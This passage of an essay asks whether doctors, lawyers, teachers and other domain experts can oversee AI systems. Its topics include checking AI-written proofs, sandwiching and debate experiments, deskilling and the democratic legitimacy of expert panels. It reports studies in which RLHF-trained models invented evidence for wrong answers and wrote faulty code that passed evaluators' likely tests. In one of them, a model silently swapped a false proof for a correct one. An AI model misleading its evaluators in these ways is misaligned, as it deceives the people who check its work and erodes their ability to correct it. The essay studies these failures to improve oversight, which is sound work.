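Critics can object that structure only moves the need for technical judgement to the person who writes the form. In the school example, that person decided that missed pupils mattered more than overall accuracy, and the teacher may never have known there was a choice. In New York, the people who wrote the rules chose the median, and every auditor of a scoring tool had to use it.

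Defenders can reply that professions normally divide their work this way. A nurse can use a scoring chart to decide when to call a doctor without having done the research behind it, and financial auditors follow standards that other people wrote. Nobody expects a nurse to derive her own statistics, so it would be unreasonable to demand this of a teacher.

I think the reply succeeds against the objection in principle, but it also sets a standard that AI assessments have not met.

 

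Researchers can check a nurse's chart against what happened to patients. She is trained to use it and can call a doctor when a patient does not fit it. Professional bodies have certified financial auditors since the nineteenth century. Mökander concludes from safety audits that no audit is stronger than the institutions behind it, and notes that AI auditing does not yet have equally rigorous institutions.

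LLM-FACETS, the assurance prototype and the oversight template all lack a test of whether they improve users' decisions. The trial of warning cues for physicians included one, and the cues helped with that narrow task. A domain expert may well be able to work alone with a form that specialists have tested on the same kind of system and decision. With a general questionnaire, she will often need to call a specialist, and the questionnaire should specify when.

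A mistake in a standard form also spreads further than one teacher's misreading of a table, which affects a single school. If the form contains the wrong calculation, every school that uses it will make the same mistake, and their agreement may look like confirmation. Correcting the form can fix the problem everywhere at once, but only if somebody compares its results with what later happens to the pupils.

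## When the AI matches or exceeds the expert

The durability premise is that experts will still have better judgement than the AI as it improves. There is already reason to doubt this, since professionals in GDPval preferred some AI work to that of a colleague in their own occupation. Expert oversight could weaken if the AI's work becomes too hard to check, if the AI gets better at seeming right than at being right, or if experts who rely on it lose their own skill. These problems can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

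### Why checking can be easier than doing

An overseer does not need to be able to do the AI's work herself. To find the prime factors of 8,633 by hand, she might have to try 24 prime numbers in turn. If an AI tells her that the factors are 89 and 97, she can confirm in less than a minute that they multiply to 8,633. Similarly, a lawyer may need two days to find a useful precedent but only ten minutes to read one that an AI has found. In such cases, an expert can oversee a system that is much better than she is at the task.

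This works only if the answer comes with evidence she can inspect. If the lawyer asks whether any court has rejected her argument and the system answers that none has, she can't confirm this without repeating the search. A doctor can see that a treatment plan is safe, but she can't tell whether it is the best one available unless she can think of the alternatives. A loan officer can't check the system's answer until the borrower repays or defaults.

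Longer arguments are also harder to check. An expert can reject a 200-step argument as soon as she finds one wrong step, but she can accept it only after checking all 200. If one step is wrong and she has time to check 20 chosen at random, she has a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should suit expert review better than most fields, because a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased AI model and covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in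 mathematics*.

Some of the proofs also came in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a mathematician does not have to trust the AI that wrote it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, so someone had to read the proofs of the rest.

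A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

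Both the writing and the mathematics slowed experts down. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified in Lean, according to *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026).

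The model's speed makes this harder to fix. If 58 per cent of 372 main results lack a Lean proof, about 216 need a human reader. If a specialist took two weeks over each (an invented figure), one person would need more than eight years to read results that took the model the equivalent of about 650 hours. More readers would help, but each result needs someone from a small specialty, and those people have their own research to do.

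In February, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by mathematicians. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI had been confident in one attempt that reviewers then judged incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. All ten results that OpenAI released in August came with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. The October release suggests that a company may want to publish results before machine checks are available.

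### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the expert

The strongest case for machine checking came a month later. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof, which has 17 million lines of Lean code, with the company's Claude model. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checking programs, some written in other programming languages, in case Lean itself had a fault. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof.

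So experts can verify something that none of them could have produced and none can follow. But someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one people wanted, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because the Lean library already contained a statement of it to compare with. For a new question, an expert has to write or check the statement.

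A dispute about another OpenAI result shows why this matters. In October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, and described this as part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. After the Lean code came out, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that the code proves a weak form of existence that the official problem description explicitly excludes. This is one hostile critic's reading. If it is right, the announcement would be misleading even if the code passed every check, and only someone who knew the field would notice.

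The written explanation can also differ from the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which relied on the expression being equal to (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. When asked to put the proof into Lean, the model silently replaced it with a correct one. Lean accepted the result, and a user who saw only the acceptance might have concluded that the false proof was sound.

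Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code requires five and therefore proves something weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

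A correct result with an unreliable explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to use the result, but it is less useful to someone who wants to adapt the argument to a new case. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, describes a number theorist whose work became simpler after OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Nobody had yet verified the proof, and he was not sure anyone understood it.

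Lean also doesn't assess whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that experts found one of Astra's results less original than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Experts therefore remain useful for such judgements even when a machine checks the proofs.

Few other professions have anything like Lean. A program can check that the doses in a discharge summary fall within safe limits, or that the figures in a set of accounts add up, but no program can verify that a treatment plan is right for a patient, because nobody has written rules that determine the right plan.

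### Sandwiching

Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight". Methods for doing this are hard to test directly, because if the AI knows more than everyone, nobody can check whether the supervisors got the right answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021). Researchers choose a task on which the AI knows more than one group of people but less than another. The less knowledgeable group supervises the AI using the method being tested, and the experts then grade the outcome. This is called "sandwiching" because the AI's knowledge falls between that of the two groups.

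For example, people with no medical training could try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors could then grade the advice. The lay people stand in for future doctors, who may face a system that knows more medicine than they do.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others concerned long stories that participants had too little time to read. People who talked to the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. This was encouraging because people seemed able to get the truth from an unreliable adviser by questioning it.

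Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the results on the factual questions. In 399 conversations, participants who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. Participants did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the others.

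An invented example shows how this could produce the original result. A person knows the answers to 40 per cent of the questions and guesses the others from four options, so she gets 55 per cent right alone. The chatbot gets 70 per cent right, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she answers what she knows and copies the rest, she will score 82 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), well above either alone. A better chatbot gets everything she knows right and 80 per cent of everything else, so it scores 88 per cent alone, and she scores the same with its help. She no longer improves on the chatbot's score, because she never had a way to catch its errors on questions she couldn't answer.

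The explanation does not fit the questions about stories, where participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on and Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern. But the explanation is still a serious problem for the durability premise. A radiologist who corrects the program only when she already knows the answer will stop being useful once the program gets right everything she knows.

### Debate between AI systems

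In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious method, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person with less knowledge decides between them. It addresses the problem of arguments so long that an expert can check only a few steps.

Suppose the two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks each for the result halfway through. If they agree, the mistake must be in the second half, and if they disagree, it must be in the first. She keeps halving the part in dispute, and after ten rounds a single step is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which she checks herself. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle a class of problems called NP. She can handle PSPACE, a class researchers believe is much larger, by judging a perfectly played debate.

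This works only if at least one system finds the error and has an incentive to expose it. The argument also has to break down into steps, and the judge has to be able to assess the last one. If both systems learned the same mistake from the same data, they may never disagree about it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of a language model each argued for a different answer over several rounds, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when they had a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60 per cent when they had no help. They also chose the right answer more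 often when the debaters were more persuasive, presumably because it is easier to argue well for a true answer.

However, these judges lacked information rather than skill. A verified quotation can settle what happened in a story for any reader. It would help a general practitioner less in judging a debate about brain surgery, because they might understand every word and still not know which surgeon was right.

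The comparison with a single adviser may also flatter debate. Real AI systems usually give the answer they consider best, and the better they become, the fewer mistakes there are for a judge to find. Recchia and colleagues therefore let the model choose its own answer. In a first experiment, 192 people questioned a version of GPT-3.5 about difficult problems, and half of them also read a short argument for each of the two possible answers. In the main experiment, 106 freelance workers answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested they investigate. The share of correct answers was:

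| Experiment | AI alone | People with AI | People with AI and extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, argument for each answer | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| GPT-4, suggested research questions | 75% | 74% | 73% |

The extra help made no significant difference in the main experiment, and participants would have done no worse by simply accepting GPT-4's answers. After their research, they were on average more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use, but many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. Experts reviewed the questions GPT-4 suggested for the problems it had got wrong, and judged only 39 per cent of them likely to help a layperson find the error.

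Results for debate itself have been better. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people judged contested claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after hearing from one. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which any such method, with human judges and a leading model, had beaten a single adviser that was free to give its best answer. Their experiments used simple methods, lay judges and models that are now old, so they provide little evidence of what a surgeon could achieve with a full debate. Testing that would bear most directly on the durability premise.

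### When training rewards approval

An AI may be hard to check by accident, but training can also make it harder to check. Developers commonly train language models with human feedback. People rate answers, and the training adjusts the model to produce answers like those rated highly. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training will reward both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. Then they asked people to judge the models' work from before and after the training, allowing three to ten minutes per item.

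The training made evaluators more likely to approve the models' work, but it did not make the work correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions about a text and 18.3 for the programs. Some of the trained models invented or selected evidence to support a wrong answer. Some wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests evaluators were likely to try.

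Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. A developer who only wanted satisfied customers could produce the same result without noticing, because approval would go up. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had only three minutes, so the size of the effect may be different for a modern system and an unhurried professional. Many overseers, however, get less than three minutes.

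A standard based on expert judgement becomes a weaker test once developers train on it. If a panel of doctors writes a rubric and a developer trains its chatbot to score well on it, a high score will partly reflect that training. The chatbot may have learned to include a sentence about emergency care that satisfies one of the rubric's criteria without helping the patient. Certifiers should therefore use cases, and preferably criteria, that the developer did not train on.

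### What persuasion studies imply for professional review

AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, according to *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests that persuasiveness doesn't always come from better arguments, so it may be harmful. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with AI systems, and the methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This seems to conflict with the finding by Khan and colleagues that persuasive debaters helped judges find the truth. The difference may be that the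 debaters in Khan's study each had an opponent who could expose a false claim, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

These studies do not show that a chatbot could persuade a radiologist to dismiss a bleed she can see. The participants were giving to charity or changing their minds about a tax, not making professional judgements, and they had no scan to look at and no duty to check. The results also do not measure how often experts accept wrong answers in their own field, which an overseer's employer needs to know.

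They do undermine the common practice of asking an AI system to justify itself and judging whether the answer is convincing. If the system can make a good case for almost anything, an expert learns little from being convinced. The danger is greatest when she has no other evidence, such as when a credit-scoring system explains why an applicant will default. A hospital or bank could reduce this danger by having reviewers record their own view before they read the system's explanation, and by asking them to check its evidence instead of rating its reasoning. These steps have limits, since the participants in the GPT-4 experiment did their own research and many still moved towards its wrong answers.

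### Whether experts lose their skill

An expert could also become a worse overseer while the AI stays the same. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Doctors' skill is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

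Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. Afterwards, the centres did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after:

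| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had got used to the software pointing out growths and looked less carefully when it was off.

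However, the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so another change at the same time could have caused the fall. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. They also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients may have differed too, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some patient characteristics.

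Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations (third row of the table), a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since the software is supposed to help, this suggests that something, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients, was lowering detection in all examinations. Loss of skill could still account for part of the difference, but the study doesn't show how much.

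A better test would randomly assign some doctors to get the software now and others a year later, then compare how well both groups do without it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent would require about 820 examinations in each group, and more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

If a doctor using the software finds more growths than she used to find alone, patients may be better off despite any decline in her own skill. But to oversee the software, she has to find what it misses, and for that she needs the skill she may be losing. Doctors who train with the software from the start may never acquire that skill. A hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI so that doctors can practice and be tested, though some patients would then go without a useful tool.

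### Checking AI with the help of AI

Supporters of expert oversight respond to all three problems by proposing to give the expert her own AI assistant. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In rater assistance, an AI system points out possible flaws in an output, or does part of the checking, and a person gives the verdict. In hybridisation, people and an AI system judge separately, and a rule determines whose verdict to use in each case, for example based on how confident the AI is.

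An invented example shows what hybridisation could gain. An AI reviewer is confident about 80 of every 100 outputs and judges 98 per cent of those correctly. It judges only 70 per cent of the other 20 correctly, while an expert would manage 85 per cent. If the AI judges everything, it makes 7.6 errors on average. If the expert takes the 20 doubtful cases, the total falls to 4.6. She also reads 20 outputs instead of 100, so she has more time for each. But 1.6 of the remaining errors are among the outputs she doesn't review, and she can find them only by reading a sample of those outputs.

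*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the paper behind their post, tested both methods on fact-checking AI answers. Combining human and AI verdicts based on confidence did better than either alone. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate reliance.

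An assistant can give an expert good grounds for rejecting an output but much weaker grounds for accepting one, because checking a reported error is easier than searching for errors. If an assistant tells a doctor that a summary leaves out a blood thinner and shows her the line in the patient's record, she can confirm the omission in seconds and barely has to trust the assistant. If it reports that it found no problems, she would have to repeat its work to confirm that.

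An expert who relies on an AI assistant to check another system's output has to trust that the assistant looks for the faults that matter, that it would have found them, and that it does not share the system's blind spots. Mathematicians who accept a Lean proof also rely on a checker, but it is a small program that other programs can check. An AI assistant cannot be checked in this way. The best substitute is a record of how many known faults it has caught, which requires someone to have identified those faults without relying on the assistant.

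Bridgers and colleagues also argue that people will remain necessary because AI is supposed to serve human values, and only people can say what those are. A commenter on their post objected that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues asked in reply how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting people. Their reply seems right while the prediction is untested, but it would justify occasional checks by people, not human review of every case.

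Similar checks are possible when the truth eventually comes out. If the haemorrhage program became better than every radiologist at the hospital, the radiologists could no longer improve its reports by correcting them one at a time, and by the break-even formula they would probably make them worse. But the hospital could still measure the program's errors by comparing its findings with later scans, operations and patients' recovery. Nobody records what later happens to suicidal users advised by a chatbot, so an expert who knew less than the chatbot would have no such evidence and no way to find out whether it was wrong.

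## Whether oversight by domain experts is democratic

The legitimacy premise is that oversight becomes more democratic when it widens from engineers to doctors, lawyers and teachers. This is a claim about fairness, so it does not depend on how many errors these experts catch. For example, a doctor may have a right to a say in whether her hospital uses an AI system even if her judgement is no better than the system's.

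### Access, participation and power

People who call for "democratising AI" want different things. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings, which the forum post *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* also sets out:

- Use: more people can easily use AI.
- Development: a wider range of people help to design and build it.
- Profits, or benefits: more people share in what it produces.
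- Governance: decisions about AI take account of many stakeholders and reflect democratic processes.

These goals can conflict. For example, if a company lets anyone download a model, more people can use it, but nobody can withdraw it afterwards, even if most people want it gone. Seger and colleagues warn against equating democratisation with accessibility, and give governance the principal role because a society can use it to settle such conflicts.

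Domain experts may have access to evaluation tools, or take part in judging a system, without having power over whether an organisation uses it. Suppose a hospital is considering a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It could give every nurse a login to a testing tool and never ask what they found, or pay ten nurses to score the program's rankings and then buy the program despite their low scores. The nurses have power only if their verdict can change or stop the purchase.

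Power over an AI program is not enough to make oversight democratic. A chief executive may be able to switch the program off without answering to anyone it affects. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* treats a fair, free and equal procedure for making collective decisions as central to democracy. By that standard, it matters who chose the people with power and who can overrule or replace them.

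### A doctor, a patient and a citizen

The hospital has to choose a setting for its triage program. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients need treatment immediately. On the standard setting, the program sends 60 patients to the front of the queue, including 17 of those 20. On the cautious setting, it sends 160, including 19. The cautious setting finds two more emergencies, but it also moves 98 more non-urgent patients to the front of the queue.

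A doctor, a patient and a citizen would each bring something different to this choice:

| | What they know | What they may miss | Why they should have a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | Which symptoms are dangerous and how fast patients get worse | What waiting costs patients, and why some leave before anyone sees them | She works with the program and may be liable for the result |
| Patient | How it feels to describe symptoms under stress, and what a long wait costs | How the program treats other people | The program affects how soon they get care |
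| Citizen | What else the area needs and could spend the money on | Clinical risks and the experience of the queue | They help to pay for a public hospital and may need it one day |

*Information That Matters* (2024) distinguishes domain experts, such as doctors, from decision subjects, such as patients. Decision subjects are affected by a system's decisions and may want to contest them, but need not use the system themselves. For a program that predicts employment, the participants recruited as decision subjects were current or former job seekers.

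The doctor can estimate how many patients would come to harm under each setting. But she can't work out from medical knowledge alone how much extra waiting, spread over hundreds of people, is fair in exchange for treating two emergencies sooner. If she chooses the setting, she is deciding how other people should share a risk.

A patient is entitled to object to that decision, but one patient is a poor representative of the rest. Someone who waited six hours with a broken wrist might prefer the standard setting, while someone whose heart attack the program missed would probably want the cautious one. A citizen's claim depends more on who runs the hospital. In a public hospital, citizens have a claim because they pay for the service and share responsibility for it. In a private one, they mostly influence such decisions through the laws the hospital must obey.

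A doctor is also a citizen and will sometimes be a patient. Other citizens need her medical knowledge, but having it does not entitle her to a larger share of the public's right to decide.

### Expertise gained by experience

Patients can also be experts. In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed a way of classifying expertise that does not depend on qualifications. A person with contributory expertise knows enough to contribute to a field's work. A person with interactional expertise has learned enough of the field's language to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, but can't do it herself. Collins gained interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics by spending years among the physicists who study it.

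An emergency doctor who oversees an AI program has contributory expertise in emergency medicine, and interactional expertise in machine learning is a realistic goal for her. If she works with the program's developers for long enough, she may be able to ask what the program learned to predict and understand the answer, though she would still be unable to train it.

Collins and Evans also argued that people can acquire contributory expertise through experience. One of their examples was the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain deposited radioactive material after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Government scientists understood radioactivity but made too little use of what the farmers knew about how sheep behave and graze on the hills, and the official advice was worse as a result.

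On this view, someone who has managed kidney disease for twenty years may know things about its symptoms that a newly qualified doctor doesn't. Collins and Evans did not think everyone has such expertise, though, and they distinguished knowing about a subject from having a political right to make decisions about it. A citizen who has never visited the emergency department has little expertise in how it works, but may have as much right as anyone else to vote on its budget.

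*What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) describes a study in which community members and graduate students in social work labelled Twitter posts that might predict offline violence. Their judgements differed, and the community members noticed details about gangs that the students missed, even though the students had both formal training and training from community members for the task. The comparison shows that the students lacked some relevant knowledge, but Díaz and Smith say it is unclear whether a model trained on the community members' labels would predict violence better.

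### Whom machine-learning researchers call an expert

Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 publications about developing machine-learning systems that referred to experts or non-experts. Of these, 51 did not explicitly define who qualified, and in 29 papers the reviewers could not infer an obvious definition from the rest of the text either. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

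Papers that did give a basis for expertise tended to rely on education or professional standing, and seldom drew on knowledge gained outside formal education and certification. Someone who knew a benefits system only from claiming benefits for ten years would therefore rarely have counted as an expert. These papers also made little use of tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words, such as a neonatal nurse's sense that an infant has an infection.

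Even recognised experts had limited influence. Researchers mostly asked them to label data, supply facts or try out a system. Díaz and Smith found only four instances in which experts helped to formulate the problem, which includes deciding what the system should predict. A nurse could have objected at that stage to using healthcare costs as a measure of patients' needs. Experts took part in more than one phase of development in only 18 papers.

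Díaz and Smith searched titles in English and included some work from as early as the 1990s, so these figures may not reflect current practice. The figures are also based on what researchers wrote, and a team may have chosen its experts carefully without explaining how. But if researchers report only that experts approved a system, readers can't tell whose knowledge the approval rests on.

A more recent survey of practitioners suggests that developers consult a system's users most often, then domain experts, then people who are affected by the system but don't use it. According to *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 58 per cent of respondents involved typical users from outside their organisation, 23 per cent involved outside domain experts, and 11 per cent involved affected non-users, although 32 per cent said their system affected such people. Even if the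 11 per cent all belonged to the 32 per cent, about two-thirds of those who said their system affected non-users did not involve them.

When respondents involved outsiders, it was mostly to test prototypes or check whether a product was easy to use. A patient who joins at that point can say that a screen is confusing, but it may be too late to ask whether the hospital should rank patients this way.

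### Members of the public as auditors

Two studies published in 2026 asked people without AI expertise to audit AI systems. In the first, a team led from the University of Glasgow ran workshops with 17 people, including patient representatives, teachers and parents. Each participant might use one of the systems or be affected by its decisions, according to the university's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026).

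They assessed two systems. SPARRA, which NHS Scotland uses, predicts which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. It produces monthly scores for about 80 per cent of Scotland's residents, according to Responsible AI UK. The other, the School Attachment Monitor, is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

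*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants easily identified potential problems, including some that the developers did not seem to have considered. Some of the impacts they identified were missing from existing classifications of AI risks and harms, so an auditor working through a checklist based on those classifications could have overlooked them.

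Participants also wanted to change the form of the audit. The researchers had begun by looking for risks, but participants asked to record benefits too. They felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system and suggested a third option for impacts that fitted neither. They also wanted a clear explanation of what the system was for and who was running the audit.

Measurement was much harder for them. They found it daunting to decide how to measure a system's impacts, though step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics helped. They also lacked data, since SPARRA's detailed dataset is not public. A patient can suspect that the system underestimates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, but she can't check without the data. AI experts had already found bias in SPARRA, and neither kind of auditor could easily have replaced the other.

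The university reports no change to either system as a result of the workshops. This isn't a failure by the participants, because the workshops were meant to improve the tools and procedures for future audits. But while the study supports claims about what people can notice, it doesn't show whether anyone would act on what they notice.

The second study was larger but further from real oversight. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and reported results for 110 of them. Each participant read descriptions of up to three of 13 public-sector systems, used for tasks such as allocating public housing, detecting immigration fraud and monitoring students' performance. They then judged how risky a mistake would be and which groups it might harm.

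Participants had some help. They watched a short video about bias in AI, had to answer two questions about it correctly, and then saw how a fictional social worker called Eric would audit a hiring system.

Participants distinguished between high and low stakes. On a five-point scale, they rated the risk of mistakes at an average of 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy. Their ratings agreed only weakly with the severity that the researchers had assigned to each system, rising by 0.14 points for each step, or about half a point between the least and most severe systems.

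In 81.5 per cent of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk. This figure overstates how well they did, because they chose from a list, and anyone who ticked several groups had a good chance of including a right one. On average, they identified about half of the groups the researchers expected. They usually recognised risks related to race and national origin, but often missed those related to age and being a parent.

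The standard of comparison is also open to question, because Jackson and colleagues decided for themselves which groups were at risk. A participant who noticed a danger they had missed would have lost marks for it. They acknowledge that Eric, who worked on housing and employment problems, may have steered people towards social inequality. Participants may also have had no personal stake in the systems they judged, and they worked alone, whereas a real community audit would probably involve discussion.

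Jackson and colleagues did not examine whether the findings could influence how a government uses a system. Neither study gave domain experts the same task. The results show that people without technical training can suggest plausible harms, especially with good explanations and prompts. To find out whether they notice harms that doctors or teachers miss, researchers would need to give both groups the same system and check which predicted harms occurred.

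### The case against wider participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He objects that such participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing government, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral problems and oversights of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

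The objections about duplication and cost apply to SPARRA. NHS Scotland already answers to ministers, who answer to an elected parliament, and a separate citizens' panel would cost money that could pay for care. People with free afternoons would also find it easier to attend than people with two jobs, so the panel could give extra influence to those who already have the most time and confidence.

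The Glasgow study weakens the objection that participation duplicates existing procedures, since those procedures had apparently missed some of the impacts participants raised. But this shows only that participation can provide new information. A health board could get that information from interviews and still leave the decision to ministers.

Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government instead of broadening and deepening participation. For the triage program, this might mean that a public health board has to publish its reasons for choosing a setting, respond to complaints and answer to an elected minister. Most citizens wouldn't take part directly, but they could still hold someone responsible for the decision.

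Zimmermann and colleagues reply to sceptics more generally in *Don’t Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but, in their view, rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks and conclude only that critics should not dismiss it too soon.

Neither side of this dispute gives the legitimacy premise much support. If AI needs no additional democratic legitimacy, domain experts don't need to provide it, and if it does, a few professionals can't provide it simply by being professionals. Supporters of expert oversight could drop the premise with little loss, because a panel of doctors who reliably caught dangerous errors would be worth having even if it weren't democratic.

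### Self-interest and influence on expert panels

Professionals also have their own interests. A radiologist may judge a program too harshly because she fears it will replace her, or too leniently because she hopes it will shorten her working day. The American College of Radiology's draft recommendation that only licensed physicians use imaging AI may protect patients, but it also protects physicians' work. Loyalty to an employer can distort judgement too, as with the hiring and lending professionals who put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

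One response is to name the experts. Forum AI, which builds evaluations from expert judgement, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that people with public reputations are harder to pressure than anonymous raters because their names are at stake. This should help where others can show that a verdict was wrong, such as when a cardiologist approves a lethal dose. It helps less with politically contested questions, Forum AI's speciality, where critics may never agree that an expert made a mistake. The policy also excludes people who know a great deal but have no public reputation, including most patients.

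Forum AI mixes different types of expert so that each can catch distortions the others miss. For a news story about a disputed military strike, it suggests a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic. These three probably share fewer blind spots than three academics would. But all three are professionals, and the example includes nobody from the place where the strike happened.

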